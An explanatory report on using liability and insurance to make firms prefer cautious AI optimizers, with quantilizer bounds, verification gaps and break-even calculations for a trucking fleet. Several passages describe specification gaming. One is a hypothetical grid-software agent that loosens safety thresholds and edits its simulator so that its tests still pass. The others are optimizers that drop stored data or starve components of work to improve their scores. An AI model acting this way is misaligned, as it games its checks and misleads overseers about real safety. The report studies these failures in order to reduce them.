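# Liability and insurance as incentives for cautious AI optimization in operations

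## The choice between stronger and more cautious optimizers

A logistics company that wants AI to route its trucks can choose between two systems. One looks for the lowest cost. The other accepts a slightly higher cost to stay within limits the company has tested or engineers have proved safe, such as a cap on driving hours or a ban on heavy vehicles passing a school at closing time. The cautious system will probably cause fewer serious accidents. But it will usually save less money, and the company gives up those savings every year to avoid an accident that might never have happened.

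Under liability law, courts can order a company to pay for harm that its trucks do to other people, and an insurer that takes over this risk can charge more for a dangerous operation than for a careful one. If liability and insurance added enough to the cost of the riskier system, the company would have a financial reason to buy the cautious one. The same reasoning applies to other firms that let AI schedule, dispatch or control physical work, such as in warehouses, power grids or the cooling plants of data centres.

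### What an objective leaves out

An operational optimizer is an AI system that chooses schedules, routes, settings or other operating decisions to score well on a stated objective. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes one used in a Polish warehouse with more than 17,700 picking locations. FM Logistic started with its existing program, which built each picking tour one step at a time, and gave it to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to rewrite code, scores each rewrite and builds on the best ones. The score was the average distance travelled per pick over a sample of 60 tours, with penalties for unworkable plans, such as those that overloaded a forklift or assigned the same box twice. The winning program improved routing efficiency by 10.4%, which at full scale saves over 15,000 kilometres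 of driving a year.

The penalties that Klimowicz and Nawalgaria mention all concern whether the plan gets the orders out. None covers near-misses between the electric trucks that share the floor, or strain on their drivers. These penalties are only examples, and the company may well control those hazards in other ways (the new program consists of readable rules that staff can review and adjust). Still, when a score omits a hazard, an optimizer will choose a shorter tour even if it makes that hazard worse.

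When an objective omits a harm, the reason is often that nobody thought of it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from software engineering. In one, an optimizer made a data store about six times faster by no longer storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on demand, and nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in. Another optimizer, told to balance the load across the parts of a model, improved its score by sending some parts no work. A trucking equivalent would be a timetable that drivers can meet only by skipping their breaks.

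A company may also leave a harm out of the objective because other people bear most of it, even when the company knows that night deliveries wake a street or that a tighter timetable makes a crash more likely. Liability can correct this kind of omission by making the company pay for the harm. It does much less about harms that nobody at the company foresaw, though it may make managers wary of pushing any objective too hard.

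They have some reason to be wary. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measurable proxy for harm can track real harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy. A count of hard-braking events may be a fair guide to dangerous driving until an optimizer finds routes on which drivers seldom brake hard but often pass close to cyclists. Strong search is also becoming widely available to buy. Beyer (2026) announced in July, in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, that any Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve by supplying a baseline algorithm and some goals.

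A stronger optimizer is not always less safe, though. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports using the system on a standard power-grid problem, which is to find the cheapest way to run generators within the physical limits of the network. A neural network that had found workable solutions 14% of the time found them more than 88% of the time afterwards. Better search can help to respect limits that engineers have written into the problem, but the risk remains that it will violate limits nobody wrote down.

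### Building in caution

Mild optimization means stopping short of the highest-scoring action to limit harm when the objective is incomplete. One design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted baseline, such as an experienced dispatcher, would take.

Google made a rougher version of the same choice in its own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and picks the cooling settings that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The system discards any action in which it has low confidence. A local control system then checks each instruction against its own constraints, and human operators can take over at any time. Google also confined the optimizer to a narrow operating range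 and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

Those savings still averaged around 30%. An earlier system, which only advised the operators, had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, according to Google (2016), but the two figures use different measures, so the difference between them does not show how much caution reduced the savings. Google also meant its caution to be temporary, since Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

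A verified system goes further, in that its actions provably satisfy a safety specification, given a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues divide such a system into three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's decisions affect its surroundings. For the trucking company, it would cover travel times, stopping distances, weather and the behaviour of other drivers, with the uncertainty about each. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of any driver exceeding the legal hours in a given week stays below one in 10,000. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Other people can check that proof without understanding how the AI works.

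Checks can also run while the system operates. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) pairs a learned grid controller with a filter that simulates each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones, though simulation does not prove an action safe. In the paper's results, simpler learned controllers were brittle under stress, and methods that pursued safety alone were too conservative. How much a firm like the trucking company gives up for caution therefore depends a good deal on how engineers build the caution in.

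### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof of safety relies on a specification and a model, and either can be wrong. Krentsel and colleagues use "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and "model gap" for the difference between the model and the real world. If the trucking company's specification limits driving hours but omits the hours that drivers spend loading, a flawless proof will still permit exhausted drivers, which is a requirement gap. If the model assumes dry-road braking distances in January, trucks can still crash even though the specification is correct, which is a model gap.

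Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify these gaps as closed in an open, changing world. Their exceptions are small, self-contained problems, such as a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. Road transport is very different from these problems, and its models also become outdated as vehicles, roads and customers change after the engineers have finished their proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify the doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system whose proof covers $n$ steps will satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Even with a proof, then, a model with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong on any given day guarantees only a $0.999^{365}$, or about 69%, chance that the system will meet its specification for a full year. The actual chance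 may be higher, because a wrong model need not lead to an accident.

The verifier can fail too. In July 2026 someone published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepted it, and so did an independent checker. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core on which every other result depends, and nobody identified the exploit for three days (Openwall, 2026).

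Proofs are still useful for the code they cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a data-compression library that other AI agents had written and verified. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere, one in a file reader that nobody had verified and one in the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. However, a compression library is much easier to specify than a delivery network, because "unpacking returns the original file" captures most of what anyone wants from it.

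### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into a programme on verified systems. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Advanced AI models would help people build a "gatekeeper", which would model the setting where another AI would work and let that AI act only within proved limits. When the proof failed for the high-performance controller, a backup with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over.

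Dalrymple wanted to show this working in fields such as electricity grid balancing, supply chain management and clinical trials. A longer list of candidates included last-mile delivery routing, which is close to the trucking company's problem. In all of these, mistakes are serious enough that operators hesitate to automate. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes SAGEflex, a project in the programme that aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British grid. The project started from the premise that grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees. A proof of safety could give such operators savings they now forgo entirely, which is a better commercial argument for caution than any insurance discount.

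In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple also accepted that a safe system achieves nothing unless customers choose it over less safe ones. The programme therefore set aside £18 million for a strand that aimed to show in simulation that a learned controller with proved safety bounds could beat uncertified rivals on both performance and resilience. If that held generally, firms would lose nothing by choosing the verified system and would not need to be compensated for doing so.

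ARIA abandoned that strand in late 2025, before choosing a team for it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to fund would probably arrive without its money. The work on physical operations shrank as well. ARIA (2024) had offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. The second phase will not go ahead, and £22 million is going to eight cybersecurity projects instead (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

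Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It also drops the 2024 version's goal of an early international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design are still among the intended uses, and transport routing and fleet planning appear in an appendix, but Ammann expects to reach physical operations only as the tools mature. Some earlier projects continue. For instance, a team from the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building and testing systems with industrial partners.

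The trucking company can already buy the stronger optimizer, but a verified router is mostly still research. In the next few years, a cautious system (in this report, one that is mildly optimizing or verified) will probably rely on tested limits, filters and a fallback, as Google's cooling controller does, more than on a mathematical proof. Insurers would have to judge it by those safeguards.

### How insurance divides a loss

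Under an insurance policy, an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses in return for a premium. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. Suppose the trucking company has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $5 million above it, and one of its trucks causes a crash that costs $7 million. The company pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the company pays the remaining $1.95 million. The company's retained loss, the part it pays itself, is $2 million. If the policy had an exclusion for automated routing decisions, the company's retained loss could be the whole $7 million.

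First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wrecked truck or a week of lost business. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the claim. It compensates those people only if the law holds the policyholder responsible. A cyclist who cannot show that the policyholder was at fault gets nothing from the policy, and neither do residents who put up with more trucks on their street at night.

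Two problems limit what insurance can do for safety. Moral hazard means that a company has less incentive to take care once someone else pays for its losses. A company with generous cover may, for example, loosen its router's limits. Adverse selection means that the riskiest buyers tend to take cover when its price does not reflect their risk. If an insurer cannot tell a cautious router from an aggressive one and charges the same for both, companies with cautious routers subsidize those with aggressive ones. Some of the cautious companies then buy less cover or none, so average claims rise and the insurer raises the premium. An insurer can reduce both problems by observing what the system does and pricing accordingly, but this is difficult when the owner can change the software overnight.

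### Who pays for caution

Google had its own reasons to keep its cooling system within a narrow range, since an overheated data centre would have harmed Google's servers and services first. In a crash, the trucking company stands to lose a vehicle, a load and perhaps a contract, while the worst of the harm may fall on a family in another car. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. One of the unsolved problems listed in Ammann's 2026 thesis is how to keep the downsides of AI-enabled research from being left as externalities.

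Slower, safer routes cost money, no matter who benefits from them. The company's owners can pay through lower profits, or its customers through higher delivery charges. An insurer can contribute by lowering the premium, but only if it expects to save at least as much on claims. Without pressure from courts or insurers, the company has reason to buy only as much caution as protects its own trucks, contracts and reputation. How much of the remaining harm can courts and insurers make the company pay for, and would that be enough to cover the cost of the cautious system?

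## What caution costs and how it limits harm

A program that compares more plans is more likely to find ones that score well only because the objective leaves something out. Suppose the trucking company's dispatchers would send a heavy truck past a school at closing time on one day in 10,000, and the objective doesn't mention schools. A program that compares ten plans like the dispatchers' has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that uses the school street, while a program that compares 100,000 will find about ten. If the street is a shortcut, those plans will be among the cheapest, and the second program will pick one of them on most days, even though neither the objective nor the roads have changed.

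This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone aims at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. In the mildest form, the plan with the lowest estimated cost is often one whose cost the trucking company has underestimated. Next, the program may improve the measure without improving what it stands for, for instance by making the incident form longer so that people file fewer reports. Stronger search reaches timetables unlike any in the company's records, for which its estimates of fuel and fatigue no longer hold. Finally, other people game the score, such as subcontractors who learn to hide overtime. Testing is unlikely to catch them, because they have reason to behave until the tests are over.

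Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, since they would need a mathematical description of the gap between what they want and what the system pursues. A firm that tunes a router has a smaller version of the same problem. It can sensibly turn up the search gradually and watch its accident figures, but serious crashes are too rare to give much warning.

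### Why a limited optimizer can do better

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model the problem mathematically. A designer has preferences about outcomes but can give an agent only an approximate objective. The agent knows its environment perfectly and follows the policy that scores best on that objective. They compare the result with two reference points. The first is the best performance a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences, which usually means doing very little. The second is the performance of a capable agent pursuing an objective unrelated to those preferences, which they take to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two.

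Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps the grid it has. If it acts at random, it will probably cause small hiccups at most, because even getting a code change accepted takes some skill. But suppose it very capably maximizes a score based on the number of outages and regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

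The utility could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, ruling out all such failures in advance takes an impractical amount of information. The designer needs the information that identifies one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of alternatives the agent needs in case the first ones can't be reached. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The proof makes the strong assumption that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this only partly, by letting the agent generalize within groups of outcomes.

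They then limit the agent. Let $P_0$ be a baseline spread of probability over the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a new spread $P$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{score}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The second term is a standard measure of how far $P$ departs from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimizes. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent reproduces the baseline, and as $\lambda$ rises it gives more weight to high-scoring policies. Under their "Goldilocks' Law", any information budget, however small, allows some objective that, with some $\lambda$ above zero, does better on average than the baseline, provided that the baseline policies sometimes differ in real worth. Limited optimization can therefore do better than no optimization and, where their conditions for catastrophe hold, better than full optimization too.

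A utility could not use this theorem to set its controls. The theorem proves that a good setting exists for some suitable objective, but it doesn't identify the setting or show that the gain is worthwhile. The catastrophe also depends on what the agent can access. A router that only reorders delivery stops can still send a truck down the wrong street, but it cannot edit its own tests as an agent that writes grid software can.

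### The quantilizer bound

The quantilizer is the better candidate for a bound that a firm can put numbers into. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the result, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the definition and a proof.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the dispatchers choose plan $a$. The quantilizer ranks the dispatchers' plans by score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws from those at random in the dispatchers' own proportions. Because the surviving probabilities add up to only $q$, it divides each by $q$ to make them add up to one. (The plan at the cut-off may get less than that.) Every other plan gets zero. So for every plan, the quantilizer's probability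 $Q(a)$ satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the expected harm from plan $a$ that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the dispatchers' expected harm. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why.

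On one day in 10,000, the dispatchers would choose the plan that sends a truck past the school. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose it on at most one day in 1,000. If the dispatchers cause $200,000 of expected harm a year, the quantilizer causes at most $2 million, and it reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from the best-scoring tenth of plans. If harm is unrelated to score, the expected harm stays at $200,000, and if the cheaper plans tend to be safer, it falls. A full optimizer has no comparable limit. If all $200,000 came from a plan that the dispatchers choose on one day in 10,000, a program that chose it every day would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year, though the company would presumably stop it after the first crash.

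A promise to be no more than ten times as dangerous as the present staff still offers buyers little reassurance, and it holds only under certain assumptions. One is that the score's errors are mainly omitted harms. Carey shows that the guarantee still holds if there are also hidden benefits of limited size, but fails if both hidden harms and hidden benefits can be unlimited. In that case, very good plans could offset terrible ones in the dispatchers' average, and the quantilizer might select only the terrible ones.

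The guarantee also requires the quantilizer to draw only from choices the dispatchers would make. A program that takes even one action they would never take loses the guarantee, and in practice a developer has to infer their other choices from a sample of past plans. A plan must also be as safe when the program uses it as when the dispatchers do. If dispatchers use a steep road only after phoning the driver about ice, a program that chooses the road without the phone call creates a different risk. Finally, someone has to estimate the $200,000, which is hard when most of it comes from crashes that have not happened yet.

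The bound also gives a rough idea of what caution costs. Suppose the daily cost of the dispatchers' plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. The mean of the cheapest tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations below the overall average, so a 0.1-quantilizer saves about $1,750 a day. A program that takes the cheapest of 100,000 such plans saves about $4,400. The firm's efficiency loss, the savings it gives up by using the cautious system, is therefore about $660,000 over a year of 250 working days. On these assumptions, making a quantilizer more aggressive increases potential harm much faster than savings. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 raises the daily saving to roughly $2,700, but it raises the ceiling on harm from $2 million to $20 million.

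### Many decisions in a row

A dispatcher makes a new plan every day, and some harms come from several days' plans combined. Suppose the dispatchers give a driver one of the tightest tenth of schedules on one day in ten, independently each day. The driver then has five tight days in one five-day week out of 100,000. If the tightest schedules are also the cheapest, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning picks one every day, so the driver has five tight days every week. That is 100,000 times as often, or $(1/q)^5$ with $q = 0.1$. For $n$ separate choices, the ratio can reach $(1/q)^n$.

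If each day's harm depended only on that day's schedule, the yearly total would still be at most ten times the harm from the dispatchers' own schedules. The ratio compounds for harms that build up, such as fatigue, skipped maintenance or a depot slowly running out of spare trucks.

The company could restore the factor of ten by drawing from the cheapest tenth of whole weeks instead of days. But good and bad days partly cancel out within a week, so weekly costs vary less than five times as much as daily costs. In the bell-curve example, with independent days, the weekly quantilizer saves about $3,900 a week, compared with $8,800 for the daily one. Extending the guarantee to harms that build up over a year would reduce the savings from $440,000 a year to about $28,000, and the company would have to know the year's orders in advance.

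Taylor was aware of the difficulty, and MIRI reports that she found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the idea to a standard model of step-by-step decisions and proves that computing the cautious policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. The method treats the unknown harm as a penalty that the system incurs as it goes along. For the tired driver, the model would have to track how much the driver has worked that week, so someone would have to think of fatigue first.

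### What can still go wrong in a verified system

A verified system has almost the opposite weakness. It can improve on the dispatchers' safety record, but only for harms that someone has specified. One can bound the yearly chance of a serious accident by adding up four probabilities:

$$p_{\text{total}} \le p_{\text{allowed}} + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{spec}} + p_{\text{code}}.$$

The first term is the chance of a specified harm that the proof permits. The second and third are the chances of an accident from a model gap and from a requirement gap, and the fourth is the chance that the software or equipment in operation differs from what the engineers proved. The total is an upper bound because some of these failures will overlap.

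If the four figures for the trucking company are 0.1%, 2%, 3% and 0.5%, the total is 5.6%. An engineer who improves the proof enough to halve the 0.1% reduces the total only to 5.55%. The same effort spent asking drivers what the specification leaves out might reduce it far more. The proof supplies only the smallest of the four figures, and the company has to estimate the rest from tests, incident reports and experience.

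*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows these weak points in practice. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building controls, used a learning system to run the cooling plants at two sites. The controller has no formal proof, but it works within explicit limits, 59 on its actions and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. Every five minutes it generates about 100,000 permitted actions, discards those it predicts will break a sensor limit, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty.

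The AI controller can guarantee the limits on actions because it never sends a forbidden setting. It can keep sensor readings within their limits only as far as its predictions are right, and those can go out of date as heat exchangers clog or are cleaned and as temperature sensors drift or are recalibrated. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but found it very difficult to list every limit beforehand. Some of the limits they did list were so tight that the existing controller broke them too, and some combinations left no permitted action. Engineers also changed the software that passes commands to the equipment several times during the trial, and a verified plant controller would need to be verified again after each change.

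### What caution has cost in practice

The same trial gives some of the best evidence on savings under tight limits. Luo and colleagues let the learning system and Trane's rule-based controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learning system used 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It kept within the sensor limits about as often as Trane's controller. Trane had tuned its controller before the trial, so the savings would probably be larger at an ordinary plant.

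The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were running close to their maximum and the software had little to decide. Both trials ran in the mild months between seasons, so a single savings figure for a cautious optimizer may not hold year-round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the two savings figures and notes that they come from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

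Neither experiment measured the efficiency loss, because neither ran the learning system with looser limits for comparison. There is no such comparison for Google's data centres either, but Gamble and Gao reported that savings there grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. A cautious system that keeps learning may therefore save more after a year than one with looser limits would on its first day, although the latter would presumably learn too.

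In operations research, the price of robustness is the performance that a plan gives up to withstand bad conditions. A firm could measure it with the same alternating design, running its router with tight limits one day and looser limits the next, if it accepted the extra risk on the looser days. After a few months, the firm would have a fair estimate of the lost savings but almost no information about how many serious crashes the tight limits had prevented.

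The evidence on quantilizers comes from games. Carey trained systems on human play in three simple tasks, using scores that differed from the real aim. In one task, the aim was to hop forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the full optimizer leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks the full optimizers exploited the score and did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. A 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better at hopping than a plain imitation of the human players. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of those tasks, a pinball game, met the condition for Taylor's guarantee. A company that already has good dispatchers could therefore pay for a quantilizer and get slightly worse plans than its dispatchers make.

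### Google DeepMind's case against limited optimization

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) largely reject quantilizers and "satisficers", which take the first action that scores above some threshold. They conclude that such designs significantly reduce performance because they restrict planning and execution everywhere, and they do not expect the safety benefit to justify the loss. This is a forecast, and they add that hardly anyone has tested such designs in frontier AI systems. They call for more research on the trade-off between safety and performance.

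Shah and colleagues also write about a different problem from the one in this report. Their paper covers general AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults, and harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. They worry mainly about people who misuse such a system and systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. If an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, they class this as a mistake and leave it out of the paper's scope. Most accidents with an operational optimizer would also be mistakes in this sense. For mistakes they suggest more capable AI, avoiding situations with extreme stakes, staged deployment, and "shields" that verify the safety of each action. The last two are close to what this report calls a cautious system.

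Shah and colleagues' objection to quantilizers seems to apply to trucking. In the bell-curve example, a 0.1-quantilizer gave up about 60% of the optimizer's savings and still allowed ten times the dispatchers' harm. Few firms would give up that much for so weak a guarantee, and the figures are worse for harms that build up. Real dispatch costs will not follow a neat bell curve, but a quantilizer would still randomize every decision, including the many that could never hurt anyone, which is the underlying problem Shah and colleagues identify.

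A firm with a narrow optimizer can usually be more selective about what it restricts. The trucking company can freely optimize how it loads trucks in the yard and where it buys fuel, and restrict only drivers' hours, speeds and the streets near schools. Taylor had a related idea, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designer names a domain in which the system must have little effect and lets it optimize more freely elsewhere. The controllers in the cooling plants saved 9% and 13% under a total of 83 limits on their actions and sensor readings, so selective limits can still leave room for substantial savings.

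So for narrow systems, Google DeepMind's judgement looks right about quantilizing everything but too pessimistic about limits placed where the danger is. But such limits lose the quantilizer's main advantage, some protection against harms that nobody listed. They also cost the most when the firm has the least spare capacity. A cap on driving hours may cost the trucking company almost nothing on an ordinary day, but in the week before Christmas the company may have to hire more drivers or turn orders away.

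## When the savings would repay the lost efficiency

Before it turns orders away at Christmas, the trucking company will want to know whether caution would save more money than it loses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) address the similar question of when to let an AI agent act on its own. They consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The company can calculate this balance for both optimizers and buy the one with the better result.

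Subtracting one balance from the other, and adding the business that a firm can do only if it has insurance, gives a decision rule. The cautious system pays when

$$\Delta P + \Delta R + B \;>\; E + V.$$

All five terms are in dollars a year. $E$ is the efficiency loss. $V$ is the cost of verification, including tests, outside audits, any proofs, and repeating them when the software changes. $\Delta P$ is the premium saving, which is what an insurer would charge for the strong system minus what it would charge for the cautious one. $\Delta R$ is the fall in the firm's expected retained loss. $B$ is the profit on business that requires insurance, counted only if insurers will cover the cautious system but not the strong one.

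The company can observe most of these. It can measure $E$ by running tight and loose limits on alternate days, find $V$ in its invoices and payroll, and check its contracts to see which customers insist on insurance. To find $\Delta P$, it has to ask an insurer to quote for both systems, because premiums also change for other reasons. ATRI (2026), the American trucking industry's research institute, found that liability premiums per mile rose 18.6% from 2021 to 2024 while crash rates for heavy trucks fell 2.6%. Claims had become much more expensive. A company that switched to a cautious router in those years could have earned a discount and still paid more than before.

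$\Delta R$ is much harder to observe. Let $r_i$ be the retained part of loss $i$, and let $p_i$ and $p_i'$ be the yearly chances of that loss with the strong and the cautious system. Then

$$\Delta R = \sum_i (p_i - p_i')\, r_i.$$

The firm can work out $r_i$ from its policy, but it has to estimate the chances. Its records give a fair idea of how often trucks scrape parked cars, but not of how often one will hit a school bus. Many firms don't attempt the estimate. Only 14% of respondents to a survey in Aon's *A New Era of Converging Risks and Accelerating Disruption* put a figure on their exposure to the top ten risks.

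Insurance changes who gets the benefit of caution without adding to it. Suppose the cautious router reduces the company's expected losses by $1 million a year, and the insurer would have paid 60% of those losses. The company keeps $400,000 through $\Delta R$. It gets the other $600,000 only if the insurer recognizes the improvement and lowers the premium to match.

### A break-even example

Suppose a firm has $500 million of annual operating costs. The strong optimizer would save it 5%, or $25 million a year, and the cautious one 4%, or $20 million, so caution costs $5 million a year. The firm pays $2 million a year for liability insurance, and its insurer offers a 25% discount for using the cautious system, which saves $0.5 million. If verification costs nothing and no business depends on insurance, $\Delta R$ has to make up the other $4.5 million. Suppose the firm is worried about a disaster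 that would cost it $450 million after insurance. The cautious system then has to cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 4.5/450, or one percentage point.

If the strong optimizer has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster each year, even a cautious system that removed the risk completely would save only $2.25 million. The firm would also struggle to estimate the yearly risk from experience, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster if the risk is 1% and an 82% chance if it is 2%.

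Losses of this size do happen. In August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The mistake cost the firm more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it (Los Angeles Times, 2013, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*). The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that Knight had lacked adequate safeguards. But Knight lost its own money, so a discount on liability insurance would not have reflected that risk.

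The table shows variations of the example. The last column gives how much the yearly chance of the $450 million loss would have to fall for the firm to break even.

| Case | Efficiency loss | Premium saving | Still to recover | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5m | $0.5m | $4.5m | 1.00 point |
| 40% discount | $5m | $0.8m | $4.2m | 0.93 points |
| $10m premium, 25% discount | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m | 0.56 points |
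| $10m premium, 40% discount | $5m | $4m | $1m | 0.22 points |
| Cautious system saves 4.8% | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | 0.11 points |

The larger discount of 40% makes little difference on a $2 million premium, even though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that it is about the most nuclear insurers have offered for good engineering. Restricting only the dangerous decisions, so that the cautious system saves 4.8% instead of 4%, would help far more than any discount could. A verification audit costing $0.5 million a year would use up the whole discount in the starting case.

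Without $\Delta R$ or $B$, a 25% discount repays the efficiency loss only if the premium is at least four times that loss, and a 40% discount only if it is at least two and a half times. If the loss equals 1% of a firm's operating costs, the premium must therefore be at least 4% of those costs with the 25% discount, or 2.5% with the 40% discount. In the example, the premium is only 0.4% of operating costs.

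### What firms pay for liability

That 0.4% is, if anything, high for a large firm. McKnight and Hinton (2023), in *Tort Costs for Small Businesses*, estimate that American firms with revenues above $50 million had tort costs of $4.75 per $1,000 of revenue in 2021, including compensation, legal costs and insurers' overheads. Dividing their estimate of the insured part by revenue gives about $2.54 per $1,000, or 0.25%. At these average rates, a firm with $500 million of revenue would have tort costs of about $2.4 million, of which about $1.3 million would be insured. Even if a cautious system prevented every claim against the firm, the savings would repay less than half of a $5 million efficiency loss. The study's sponsor, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, campaigns against high tort costs, so the estimate is unlikely to be too low.

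Including a firm's other risks doesn't change the conclusion much. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a survey in which organizations spent an average of $9.95 per $1,000 of revenue on all their insurable risks in 2018, including damage to their own property, worker injuries and risk-management staff. For the firm with $500 million of revenue, that is about $5 million. The firm would have to eliminate all of these costs to justify giving up 1% in efficiency.

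Tort costs take up a much larger share of revenue in trucking. In *Tort Costs in America*, McKnight, Hinton and colleagues (2025) put them at $25 per $1,000 of revenue in North Dakota, the state with the lowest figure. They calculate that bringing every state down to that level would cut the industry's tort costs by 40%, which implies a national average of around $42. For vehicles outside the trucking industry, such as a retailer's delivery vans, the lowest state figure is about $1, partly because transport is a small part of what those firms do.

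ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) provides real costs for the example. The average American truck cost $2.336 per mile to run in 2025, including 10.6 cents (4.5%) for liability and cargo premiums. At that average, $500 million pays for about 214 million miles, the work of roughly 2,500 trucks. Fleets with more than 1,000 trucks pay lower premiums, 7.6 cents per mile, but they also pay 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. At these rates, the firm in the example would pay about $16 million in premiums and bear another $19 million in costs directly.

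A 25% discount would now offset about $4.1 million of the $5 million efficiency loss. The firm could recover the rest by reducing its direct costs by 5%, even if it prevented no $450 million disaster. It could also see the improvement within a few years, because a fleet of 2,500 trucks has enough minor crashes to show a trend.

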